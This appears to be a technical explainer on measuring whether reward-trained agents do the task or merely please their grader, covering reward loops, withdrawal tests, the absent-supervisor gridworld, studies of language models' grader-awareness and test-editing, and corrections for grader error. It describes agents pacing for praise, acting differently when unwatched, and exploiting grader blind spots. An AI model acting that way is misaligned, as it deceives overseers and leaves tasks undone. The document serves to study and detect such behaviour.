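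$$c \, \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

which grows with $n$. The trainer's generosity becomes a bonus for taking longer.

With 107 trainers in the continuing version, success no longer depended on the discount factor, except that agents at 1 did worse, as one would expect when an endless task has no discounting. Agents at 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. The reward column also became easier to interpret. At discount factors up to 0.9, agents that received a higher ratio of reward to punishment now did significantly *better* at the task. Whether high approval is a good sign or a bad one can therefore depend on a design choice that the person giving approval never sees. (Knox and Stone also tested these agents after training had ended, which belongs with withdrawal tests.)

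The remedy has limits. It guarantees only that generosity does no harm by itself. If a trainer rewards wandering as much as progress, the agent still has little incentive to make progress. The agent in the grid could also recalculate the value of every cell many times per move, which is impossible in most realistic tasks. When Knox and Stone tried a planner that, like many practical algorithms, considered mainly situations near the agent's current position, agents in the continuing task took an average of 272 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for the full planner. They suspect that praise raised the value of familiar cells above that of unexplored ones, which started at zero, so the agent stayed where people had already praised it.

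The agents with the local planner also show why the log should continue after the first success. In the episodic version, nine of them had a perfect run early on, and about 78% of those later relapsed into slower routes. In the continuing version, eleven had an early perfect run, and about 37% relapsed. The groups are so small that the difference could be due to chance, but in both versions an early perfect run did not reliably predict another.

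### Teachers who keep paying for the loop

Knox and Stone's trainers may have created positive circuits through carelessness or because they did not understand the robot. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) argue for a different explanation, that people use reward to tell a learner which actions are right and expect it to work out the intended behaviour from that. A positive circuit does not harm such a learner, because being told twice that a step is correct is no better than being told once.

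Their task used a garden of nine tiles, where a virtual dog had to follow a path to the house in four moves without stepping on the flowerbeds. In Experiment 1a, people judged 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from a mild electric shock through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats. They also said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing at all. The researchers could therefore count a loop through the flowerbeds as positive only if the person who had set the rewards thought the dog would prefer the loop's mixture to nothing.

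Of the 39 people analysed, 36 produced at least one positive circuit. One large group rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when walking away from the house, so a dog that wanted treats could have earned them by pacing up and down the path. Most people in the second group had correctly described the goal as getting the dog to the house, so they had not misunderstood the task.

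Experiment 3a let people see a loop in action, which judging isolated moves had not allowed. Each of 180 people trained one dog over ten "game days", and a day ended when the dog reached the house or had taken ten steps. The researchers told them that their bonus depended on how well the dog later performed alone. One of six learning algorithms controlled each dog. Four maximised reward, and the other two treated each reward as evidence about which behaviour the teacher had in mind.

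People taught the whole task to the two algorithms that interpreted reward as evidence. The four that maximised reward learned to stay on the path, but they went back and forth collecting praise and did not reliably go into the house. If every step on the path earns the same reward, a dog can collect ten rewards in a day by pacing but only four by going straight home.

The failure came from combining ordinary human praise with an agent that tries to collect as much of it as possible. Two comparisons help to rule out other explanations. A simulated teacher that rewarded only reaching the house, and punished stepping into the garden or walking backwards, could teach all six reward-maximising algorithms, so the task was not too hard for them. The algorithms that treated people's rewards as evidence learned the task from the same kind of feedback, so those rewards were informative.

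The teachers could see this happening and had a financial reason to stop it. But Ho and colleagues found no sign that the teachers cut rewards for steps along the path more for reward-maximising dogs than for the others. Dogs that planned ahead, and so exploited the loops more effectively, received slightly more reward for those steps than dogs that learned by habit. The main result held when the researchers removed the dogs' random moves, and again when they replaced the dog with a virtual four-year-old on the way to the bathroom.

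Teachers do adjust their rewards somewhat. In another experiment, the dog's improvement followed a script whatever the teacher did. After it had performed perfectly for seven days, praise had declined enough that one six-step loop no longer clearly earned a net reward. But this dog had never exploited its teachers. They were praising it less because it seemed to have learned the task, and even then they kept giving some reward for the intermediate steps.

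Experiment 3a also shows that the wrong task measure can hide a failure. Ho and colleagues recorded the share of time each dog spent on the path, and the six algorithms did not differ detectably on this measure over the last four days. An evaluator who relied on it would have seen high reward and good performance, and would have missed the failure, which showed up only in the number of steps taken to reach the house.

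The teachers were rewarding the agent for staying on the path, which is also an appealing measure of performance because it is part of the task, is easy to record, and improves early. A measure that counts the same intermediate steps as the grader will tend to rise with the reward, whether or not the agent ever finishes. The log should therefore include at least one measure of completion, such as the share of attempts that reach the goal or the time taken to reach it.

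### Weaker learners can look safer

In Experiment 3a, people had more success with algorithms that were worse at maximising reward. Dogs that learned by habit completed the task more often than dogs that planned ahead, and dogs that settled for rewards they already knew did better than dogs that began with high expectations and explored more. Ho and colleagues explain that the more successful dogs failed to find the most rewarding behaviour.

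Knox and Stone found the same effect when they added a pit to their grid. In the episodic version, the agent with the weaker, local planner was significantly more likely to reach the goal ten times than the agent with the full planner. They suspect this was because the weaker agent was less likely to discover the positive circuits. But the local planner had done worse in the continuing task without a pit, where maximising reward also meant doing the task.

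An agent may therefore perform the task well during training because it is too limited to exploit the reward model. If the developers later use the same reward model with a better planner, raise the discount factor or train for longer, performance may collapse as it did with the car. Where possible, the evaluator should repeat the measurement with the strongest learner available and search the reward model directly for loops.

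### Do newer systems have the same problem?

These experiments used very small tasks and simple algorithms, and the most recent is from 2019. Later studies of live human reward use agents that see only images of their surroundings, but some of the newer designs make a positive circuit unlikely.

*GUIDE* is the best example. People expressed approval by moving a mouse over a window, which gave a continuous score from −1 to 1. The software added this score to a reward from the environment. With ten minutes of human feedback, success rates were up to 30% higher than those of an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent was tested regularly on unseen conditions, so this is good evidence that the feedback helped with the task itself.

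But in the two maze tasks the environment also subtracted 1 point for every step and gave 10 points for reaching the target. If the human and environment rewards are simply added, as in the published formula, even constant maximum approval could only bring the total for each step up to zero, so the agent could not gain by looping. Without the step penalty, constant approval would make endless wandering worth 100 points at a discount factor of 0.99, ten times the reward for reaching the target. The third task was a bowling game with ten rolls, which an agent cannot prolong. The success of Zhang and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about whether people still create positive circuits. It does suggest that designers could prevent such loops by making the step penalty at least as large as the reward a person can give per step. But the designer has to know that finishing is desirable, because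 in a task that can also end in failure, a heavy penalty could make an agent fail quickly to avoid further penalties.

*Pref-GUIDE* converted those 50 people's scores into comparisons showing which of two short clips from the same five seconds had scored higher. This removes much of the drift in people's standards. It also removes their general generosity, because a comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards. If the clips are equally long, adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the predicted choices. But the formula for episodic tasks shows that this constant can decide whether an agent finishes or delays. A designer who learns reward from comparisons therefore still has to choose the zero point. If it is so low that mediocre behaviour earns positive reward, the agent will loop again.

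Eggers and colleagues tried to correct the feedback. Their program compares a person's praise with the environment's own reward and lowers the person's score when they praise bad actions. Once the score falls too low, the program randomly turns some of the praise into punishment. In a small test where two thirds of the feedback was positive, the modified agent did better than the original, although its total reward never rose above zero within ten attempts. The method needs a correct reward from the environment during training. Where that reward exists, this may be a sensible way to use it, but the evaluator then needs a different measure of task performance, because the agent has been trained on the environment's reward.

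Two other recent studies with human teachers did not let people respond to an agent as it learned. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated recorded clips of up to 200 steps, and new agents then trained on the resulting reward models. As with Knox and Stone's car, the raters could not react to what those agents did. In *Teaching is a Process* (2026), people watched a cleaning robot learn and imagined themselves as its teacher, but could not intervene. The robot's built-in reward did include a precaution against earning the same reward twice. Two patches of dirt along the way were each worth as much as reaching the exit, but they disappeared on contact. A person giving reward with a key would have to remember what they had already rewarded.

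*Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) compares people who receive guidance in giving reward with people who do not, and scores the movements they teach with a separate "true" reward function. A side-by-side log of human reward and task performance needs a separate measure like this. However, the people in this study assigned rewards to randomly chosen positions and movements, so no learner could steer them towards behaviour that brought it more reward.

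*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) varied the weight given in an agent's reward to human feedback decoded from electrical activity at the scalp. Agents improved only gradually at a weight of 0.1 and learned best at 0.7. An evaluator could similarly vary the weight of feedback given by key presses and plot task performance against it. If performance improves as the weight increases, the reward is probably guiding the agent towards the task. If performance improves at first and then falls while the agent collects ever more approval, the evaluator has found the weight at which the agent starts to please the person instead of doing the task.

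## Withdrawing the person and running the agent again

A withdrawal test can expose an agent that works only for reward, such as the kitchen robot that often stops halfway when its owner goes out. A drop in performance is easy to measure but harder to interpret, because an agent can also do worse alone for reasons unrelated to exploiting the grader.

### Running the test

The withdrawal test has five steps:

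1. Save a copy of the agent and switch off its learning, so that its policy stays fixed.
2. Run this frozen copy with the grader present and rewarding as usual.
3. Run it from the same starting situations with no grader and no reward.
4. Repeat both conditions from starting situations that the agent never met in training.
5. Score every run by the task measure.

Scores from training are a poor substitute for step 2 because they come from earlier versions of the policy and include exploratory moves. Matching the starting situations also matters, because otherwise an unlucky batch of greasy pans could be mistaken for an effect of the owner's absence.

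Removing the person doesn't always remove the reward. In *GUIDE*, for example, Zhang and colleagues had the reward model take over for ten minutes after people stopped giving feedback. An evaluator running a withdrawal test also has to switch off any such substitute.

A frozen policy can respond only to what the agent perceives. If the robot can't see or hear its owner and doesn't take the button presses as an input, it will act the same way whether or not the owner is there. The test will then show no drop, no matter how the robot earned its reward. The simulated car in Knox and Stone's experiments was such an agent. Before testing, the evaluator should list everything that could give the agent information about the grader, such as a camera view of the owner, a status message or the wording of a prompt.

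### How many runs are enough

Suppose the robot clears the kitchen in 93% of 200 runs with its owner present and in 55% of 200 runs alone. The drop is 38 percentage points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{200} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{200}} \approx 0.040$$

or 4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 30 to 46 points. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a drop that large.

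Smaller drops take more runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{d^2}$$

runs in each condition, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates with and without the grader. For a 10-point drop near 50%, this is about 390 runs per condition. A 5-point drop needs nearly 1,600, because halving the drop quadruples the number of runs. Agents with high success rates need fewer, and about 160 runs per condition are enough to detect a fall from 93% to 83%.

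Finding no drop also leaves some uncertainty. If the robot scores 93% in both conditions, with 200 runs of each, the confidence interval for the change ranges from a 5-point drop to a 5-point gain.

These calculations assume the runs are independent. If neither the policy nor the environment involves randomness, a second run from the same start will only repeat the first. Running one robot 200 times also gives information only about that robot. To assess the method that trained it, the evaluator has to test many agents and count each as one data point, as Knox and Stone did when they calculated standard errors for their tests after training.

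### Three reasons for a drop

The agent's good behaviour may depend on the grader or the reward. This is the possibility that the evaluator is investigating.

The agent may also have unlearned the task because its learning was left on. Many algorithms treat missing feedback as a reward of zero. A robot that used to receive +1 for each clean dish and now receives nothing will gradually lower its estimate of the value of washing up, and may start doing something else. Freezing the policy rules this out. To check whether unlearning would be a problem in practice, the evaluator can run a second copy that continues to learn. If the frozen copy's performance holds steady while the learning copy's declines, unlearning caused the decline.

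Finally, an agent that wasn't exploiting the person may still do worse without them because it has lost information it needed. A robot whose inputs include the latest button press can use the presses as directions, like a child playing hot and cold. A chatbot can do the same with a user's remark that it has opened the wrong file.

Three control conditions help distinguish dependence on the grader or reward from loss of guidance. In one, the owner stays in the room but doesn't press the button. In another, the owner leaves, but the evaluator tells the robot that somebody is watching. In the last, the owner is present and reward arrives regardless of what the robot does. The evaluator can do this by replaying the presses from a different attempt, which keeps their number and rhythm but makes them useless as guidance.

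The table shows the success rates to expect from three idealised agents with frozen policies.

| Condition | Agent that works when it detects a grader | Agent that works while reward arrives | Agent that uses reward as directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader present and rewarding | High | High | High |
| No grader and no reward | Low | Low | Low |
| Grader present but silent | High | Low | Low |
| Grader absent but announced as present | High | Low | Low |
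| Reward given regardless of behaviour | High | High | Low |

Only the last condition separates an agent that works for reward from one that needs directions. Results from real agents will be less clear. An agent with a memory may eventually notice that the presses are unrelated to its behaviour, so the early part of each attempt is the most informative. The announcement is useful only if the agent believes it, which is a serious difficulty with language models.

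### When the agent goes on learning

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports a case of unlearning in a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot used TAMER, an algorithm that learns to predict how much reward a person would give for each action and then takes the action with the highest prediction. The researchers wanted the robot to stay still whenever it could see a pink ball and to drive forward if it could see only a cylinder.

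They first taught the robot to stay still in front of the ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large total. Then they taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder alone. When they put both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward.

The reward had the opposite of its intended effect because TAMER treats each reward as a measurement of how good an action is. Suppose the robot predicted a reward of 10 for staying still and 6 for driving forward. A reward of 1 for staying still is far below 10, so the algorithm lowers that prediction. Once it falls below 6, driving forward has the higher predicted reward.

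MacGlashan and colleagues report that this happened consistently, but they designed the scenario to bring out the fault and did not report the number of trials. TAMER also lost learned behavior during ordinary training, and the trainer had to repeat old lessons after teaching new ones. COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues proposed instead, avoids the problem because any positive reward makes it take the action more often, and its policy stays the same when there is no feedback.

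This matters for withdrawal tests because people tend to give less feedback as a learner improves, so a TAMER agent may begin to unlearn while its trainer is still present. A frozen copy of the TurtleBot agent, saved just before that last reward, would have stayed where it was, but an evaluator who saw the robot drive off might conclude that it would stay still only for a large reward.

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when feedback stops partway through training. Their agents learned to reach a goal in a small maze, and to drive a taxi to a passenger and then to a destination. In place of a person, a program gave +1 when a move brought the agent closer to its target and −1 otherwise. The program stopped giving feedback after 30 attempts. An agent using Deep TAMER, which learns only from human feedback, then stopped improving, while one using the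 new algorithm, DQN-TAMER, continued to improve.

DQN-TAMER makes two predictions about each action $a$ in a situation $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is the long-term reward expected from the environment, and $H(s,a)$ is the feedback expected from the person. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\alpha_q Q(s,a) + \alpha_h H(s,a)$$

The two weights start out equal, but $\alpha_h$ shrinks by 0.01% at every step and so halves about every 6,900 steps. As the person's influence fades, the agent comes to depend mostly on the environment's reward.

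The experiment supports giving an agent another source of reward if it must keep learning after the person leaves. However, it does not test withdrawal, because the agents kept learning and later improvement could have hidden a drop when the feedback stopped. An evaluator would need to freeze a copy of the agent after attempt 30 and test that copy. The simulated person also offered little to exploit. In the maze, each step away from the goal lost as much reward as a step towards it earned, so no loop could earn a net reward.

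### Starting from somewhere new

Rerunning an agent from its usual start shows whether it still follows the route it learned, but not whether it could reach the goal any other way. Knox and Stone tested this with agents trained on the continuing version of their grid task. They selected the agents that had reached the goal five times in under 300 steps and placed each one in ten different cells off the shortest route. Some agents may never have visited some of these cells. To pass, an agent had to reach the goal in under 100 steps.

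At a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of the 19 successful agents reached the goal from all ten cells. Agents trained at lower discount factors reached it less often.

Knox and Stone then put an obstacle on the shortest route, two cells below the goal, and again allowed the agents 100 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, 9 of the 19 agents found a way around it. Only 1 of 14 did at 0.9 and 1 of 12 at 1, and none did at discount factors below 0.9.

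A plain rerun would have shown little difference between these agents, because they had all learned to reach the goal from the usual start. The extra tests show what else they had learned. A trainer's reward can convey which move to make in each cell, where the goal is, or both. An agent with a discount factor of 0 gets stuck if the move its trainer rewarded is no longer possible, while a far-sighted agent can plan a detour to the reward beyond the obstacle.

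The samples are small, so 9 successes out of 19 could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 68%. Knox and Stone also point out that agents trained at different discount factors may have had different amounts of experience in the ten cells, which could explain some of the difference.

These agents could not perceive whether a trainer was present, so their failures reflect gaps in what they had learned, not a response to the reward stopping. A kitchen robot that fails in an unfamiliar kitchen with its owner away could have the same kind of gap. Step 4 of the withdrawal test therefore includes unfamiliar situations with the grader present. If the robot also fails in an unfamiliar kitchen with its owner present, the owner's absence is not the cause.

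### The absent supervisor

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an early test of whether agents behave differently without supervision, a small grid called the "absent supervisor" environment. The paper compares the problem to diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. A shortcut crosses a yellow tile, and the agent loses 30 points for stepping on it only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor has a 50% chance of being present in each attempt, and the agent can always see whether it is there. A hidden performance score deducts the 30 points whenever the agent steps on the tile, because the designers want the agent to take the long way round whether or not anyone is watching. The "supervisor" is only a setting that turns the penalty on and off, so no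 person takes part.

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the long route earns 41 points on both the visible reward and the hidden score. The unsupervised shortcut earns 47 points of visible reward but only 17 on the hidden score.

| Policy | Average visible reward | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the long route | 41 | 41 |
| Always take the shortcut | 32 | 17 |
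| Take the shortcut only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. This is unsurprising, since both had practised without the supervisor and earned more visible reward by taking the shortcut. An agent that has only acted in front of a grader has had no such practice and may behave differently when first left alone.

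Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections as one remedy. If the supervisor inspects a share $q$ of attempts and the agent can't tell which ones, the shortcut is worth $47 - 30q$ on average. The long route is worth 41, so it is the better choice when the supervisor inspects more than one attempt in five.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the same grid to language models as text. The prompt listed the available actions but didn't mention the rewards or the purpose of the task. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. The table shows that an agent that always takes the shortcut has the same 15-point gap as one that takes it only when unsupervised, so GPT-5-mini's gap of nearly 15 points isn't evidence that it behaved worse without supervision. All four models they tested this way preferred the shortcut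 whether or not the supervisor was there.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the visible reward. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached about 40 points of visible reward and 25 on the hidden score, although its training stopped before the scores had levelled off. They describe this as the same attachment to the shortcut. However, a model that always took the shortcut could get no more than 17 on the hidden score, so this one must have taken the long route in a fair share of its attempts, presumably when the supervisor was present. If so, training had taught it to behave differently under supervision, which the untrained models did not do. Comparing its supervised and unsupervised attempts would show whether this happened.

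### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Withdrawing the person is harder with language models, because a model can believe somebody is grading it when nobody is. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's belief instead of the grader. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), also describes their experiment.

The researchers trained the models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers about what the grader rewards. They didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. The documents never described how AI models respond to the grader, since the models might have imitated those responses.

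In early trials, the documents described only one authority's preferences. This didn't work, because models assumed that other authorities agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave two authorities conflicting preferences. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and the leadership prefers single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, a wish to please the leadership can't explain the difference in their behaviour.

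The measure of this difference is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \log\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}$$

where $r_1$ is how often the model uses a style when it believes that the grader prefers it, and $r_2$ is how often it does so when it believes that the other authority prefers it. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Taking logarithms of the odds makes it possible to compare common behaviours with rare ones.

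Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of o3 from different stages of its training, using three coding-style choices with no right answer. They put every pair of authorities from among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law in conflict, which required 36 specially trained copies of each version. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' preference for the grader grew from the earliest version to the latest, whichever authority opposed it. Their preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little. This counts against the idea that later versions were merely better at learning from the documents, which should have strengthened every authority's influence equally.

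The promise-breaking experiment applied the same method to honesty, with documents in which the grader rewards either finishing the task or being honest. With about 300 runs per condition, the gap in promise-breaking between the two beliefs was 78 ± 5 points for the late version and 16 ± 7 points for the early one, or about 4.2 and 0.75 on the logarithmic scale. Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, so it was the belief that the grader rewarded honesty that changed its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

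Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. A good measure of sensitivity to the grader should score these models higher than the originals, and theirs did. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

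The grader in the documents was an automated OpenAI program that scores code during training, not a human, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how a model would treat a person. A model trained on millions of automatic scores might respond less to a human rater's approval, or might respond to it in much the same way. Researchers could test this by writing documents in which human raters want one thing and the developers want another. Højmark and colleagues think the method could also be used to study sycophancy, but they have hardly explored such uses.

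A small difference between the two copies could mean that the model is indifferent to the grader, or that it failed to recall the documents during the task, as happened in some of the more complex environments. The evidence of growth over training comes from a single training run.

### Does the model think someone is grading it?

Other recent work also links models' behaviour to their beliefs about grading. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint project with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that found signs of hidden misalignment in controlled tests and tried a training method for reducing it. Højmark and colleagues report that the benefits of this training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model had been more aware of its graders during training.

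Anthropic ran the closest thing to a withdrawal test inside a model, using Claude Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader during training tasks, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Intervening on the representation gives more direct evidence than a model's own account of its reasons.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always show whether it expects to be graded. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 versions mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts they acted for the grader without mentioning it. Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never brought it up.

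When a language model does equally well with and without a grader, it may have assumed that someone was still grading it. An evaluator can make this less likely by using requests from real use for the ungraded runs, with nothing in the prompt or files that resembles a test. If internal monitoring is available, the evaluator can also compare runs in which the model seems to expect a grade with runs in which it doesn't. This comparison is weaker than a controlled experiment because the tasks that make a model expect a grade may also be harder or easier than the rest.

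## Allowing for the grader's mistakes

Every grader makes some mistakes, but an evaluator who knows how often the grader errs can try to estimate the true success rate from the approval rate. Whether this works depends on the kind of mistakes the grader makes.

### Slips, leniency and blind spots

Suppose an owner presses the wrong button on 10% of attempts by chance. These *random slips* occur independently at each judgement, so judging the same recording repeatedly reduces their effect. The majority verdict is wrong 2.8% of the time with three judgements and less than 0.1% of the time with nine. Using several graders who slip independently works just as well.

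*Constant leniency* doesn't average out. A grader who adds one point to every score will still be one point too high after a thousand ratings. More graders help only if some are too strict, which is unlikely because people lean strongly towards praise. But the extra point doesn't change which agent scores highest, and an evaluator who knows how much the grader adds can subtract it. For yes-or-no verdicts, the equivalent is a grader who approves every kind of failure at the same rate, say 20%. A low pass mark is not constant leniency in this sense, because it excuses some failures every time and others never. For example, an owner who always overlooks up to two dirty dishes will teach the robot to leave two.

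That owner has a *fixed blind spot*, an error that recurs whenever the agent behaves in a certain way. Showing the owner the same recording again produces the same wrong verdict. Adding graders helps only as far as their blind spots differ. If three graders each misjudge their own random 10% of behaviours, their majority still misjudges about 2.8% of behaviours, and always the same ones.

An evaluator can measure slips by having a grader judge some recordings twice. A grader who slips 10% of the time will give conflicting verdicts on 18% of the repeats. Perfect agreement rules out slips but is no evidence against blind spots, since a grader with a blind spot makes the same mistake each time.

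### Correcting the approval rate

Let $p$ be the agent's success rate and $q$ its approval rate. The *correct-approval rate* $s$ is the share of successful attempts that the grader approves, and the *false-approval rate* $f$ is the share of failed attempts that the grader approves. Approved attempts are either successes or failures, so

$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

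Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when a language model grades other models' answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that it requires $s$ and $f$ to differ, because a grader who approves successes and failures equally often provides no information about $p$.

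If the kitchen robots' owner approves 95% of successes and 20% of failures, the robots' 90% approval rate implies a success rate of $(0.90-0.20)/(0.95-0.20)$, or about 93%. The corrected rate is higher because the owner's wrongful rejections outnumber their wrongful approvals. With these error rates, the correction raises the estimate when the approval rate is above 80% and lowers it when the approval rate is below 80%.

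Now suppose the robot hides dishes behind the bread bin and the owner approves 82.5% of its failures. With a success rate of 60%, the approval rate is $0.95 \times 0.60 + 0.825 \times 0.40 = 0.90$, as before.

| In 1,000 attempts | Competent robot | Robot that fools its owner |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 933 | 600 |
| Successes approved | 887 | 570 |
| Failures | 67 | 400 |
| Failures approved | 13 | 330 |
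| Total approved | 900 | 900 |

The owner's log looks the same in both cases, and a longer log would only measure the 90% approval rate more precisely. With $s$ at 95%, that rate is compatible with any success rate from 0% to about 95%, depending on $f$. An evaluator who assumes $f = 0.20$ for both robots will "correct" the score of the second robot, which is exploiting the grader, from 90% to 93%, further from its true success rate of 60%.

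The mistake is the *independence assumption*, which holds that the grader's chance of error depends only on whether the agent did the task, not on how it acted or which policy it follows. This is reasonable for slips and constant leniency, but it fails for blind spots if one agent's failures fall into them more often than another's.

Approval data sometimes reveal that the assumed error rates are wrong. In this example, an approval rate of 97% would give a corrected success rate of 103%. Ausvet's online calculator for disease surveys flags such results as inconsistent with the assumed error rates. But the robot that fools its owner passes this check, because its corrected success rate is a plausible 93%.

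### When three approvals count as one

Some learning algorithms allow for the grader's mistakes during training. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, introduced one called Advise, which treats "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best instead of as reward to collect. Its main parameter is the *consistency* $C$, the probability that a label agrees with the best policy. If an action has received $\Delta$ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

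$$\frac{C^\Delta}{C^\Delta + (1-C)^\Delta}$$

This assumes the action is equally likely to be good or bad before any labels arrive. At $C = 0.8$, each favourable label multiplies the odds that the action is good by $0.8/0.2 = 4$. If favourable labels outnumber unfavourable ones by three, the odds are 64 to 1, which is a probability of $0.512/(0.512+0.008)$, or about 98%.

Multiplying the odds is valid only if each label has an independent chance of being wrong. Suppose instead that the grader has one fixed opinion of this behaviour, with an 80% chance of being correct. The first label gives odds of 4 to 1. The next two are certain to agree with it, so they add no information and the probability stays at 80%. After ten such labels, Advise would give a probability above 99.999%, although the correct figure would still be 80%.

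Griffith and colleagues explicitly assume that the person knows the right answer and that noise in the channel between person and agent garbles some of the labels. Under that assumption, an agent with enough labels can find the best action as long as the consistency, $C$, is not 0.5. At $C = 0.55$, for example, 300 labels on a good action would include, on average, 30 more favourable labels than unfavourable ones, enough to give a probability of about 99.8% that the action is good. If the person has a blind spot, the same calculation makes the agent increasingly certain of a wrong answer.

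The experiments tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher whose labels were wrong at a chosen rate. When the teacher labelled every action, agents using Advise learned faster in both games than agents without feedback, even at $C = 0.55$. This is good evidence that the method copes with random mistakes, but the simulated teacher had no blind spots, so the experiments didn't test whether the method copes with those.

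Griffith and colleagues also tested wrong guesses of $C$. When the true consistency was 0.8, agents that assumed 0.55 gained little from the feedback, while agents that assumed 1.0 learned faster in these games. They suggest using the closest overestimate, but add that overestimating can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is scarce. The advice suits a learner that, like theirs, also receives a reliable reward from the game, because that reward can correct overconfidence in the feedback. An evaluator who relies on approval alone has no second source of reward to correct it.

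Griffith and colleagues thought that a fixed $C$ might not suffice for real people. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the need to know $C$ in advance as a limitation of Advise. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) instead estimates a separate value for each trainer during learning. Without correct labels to compare against, any such method has to judge trainers by how well their labels fit the other evidence, including other trainers' labels. If most trainers miss the hidden dishes, the one who sees them may look unreliable.

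A single consistency value per trainer also doesn't show which situations that trainer misjudges. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) proposes estimating consistency separately for groups of situations. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), artificial trainers that had specialised in one way of doing a task had learned little about situations outside it. A person may likewise judge unfamiliar behaviour less accurately, so their error rate can rise simply because the agent has started doing something new.

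### How training finds the blind spots

A grader can be right about nearly everything and still be a poor guide for training. For example, an agent might have 1,000 possible behaviours, of which 20 are good. Suppose the grader always approves the same 95% of the good behaviours (19) and the same 1% of the bad ones (about 10). Roughly a third of the approved behaviours are then bad, although the grader misjudges only about 1% of all behaviours.

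If an agent is trained until it settles on a behaviour that the grader always approves, and it is equally likely to find any of these behaviours, it has a one in three chance of ending up with a bad one. The chance is higher if the bad ones are easier to find, as hiding an object from a camera is easier than grasping it. It also rises if the search is larger and the additional behaviours are bad. With 10,000 behaviours and the same 20 good ones, the grader approves about 100 bad behaviours, which make up 84% of those it approves.

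Random slips at the same rate would do far less harm. Each bad behaviour would win approval 1% of the time and each good one 95% of the time, so an agent that tried them often enough would choose a good one. With fixed errors, the agent can find a bad behaviour that the grader consistently approves and keep repeating it.

This is also why an error rate measured before training can be useless afterwards. If the evaluator tests the grader on randomly chosen behaviours, the false-approval rate is 1%. If the trained agent has settled on one of the 10 bad behaviours that the grader approves, all of its attempts fail and the grader approves them all, so the false-approval rate is 100%. The correction formula, with the old rates of 95% and 1%, then gives an impossible success rate of 105%. It gives the same result for an agent that has settled on an approved good behaviour, because the grader approves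 all of that agent's attempts too. The impossible result shows that the old error rates no longer apply, but not whether the agent is doing the task.

### What reward alone cannot reveal

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) modelled this problem mathematically. Each state the agent can be in has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only an observed reward, which may differ from the true one because of a faulty sensor, a software bug or a deceived supervisor. They call a state "corrupt" if the two differ. An agent's *regret* is how much less true reward it gets than the best possible policy would.

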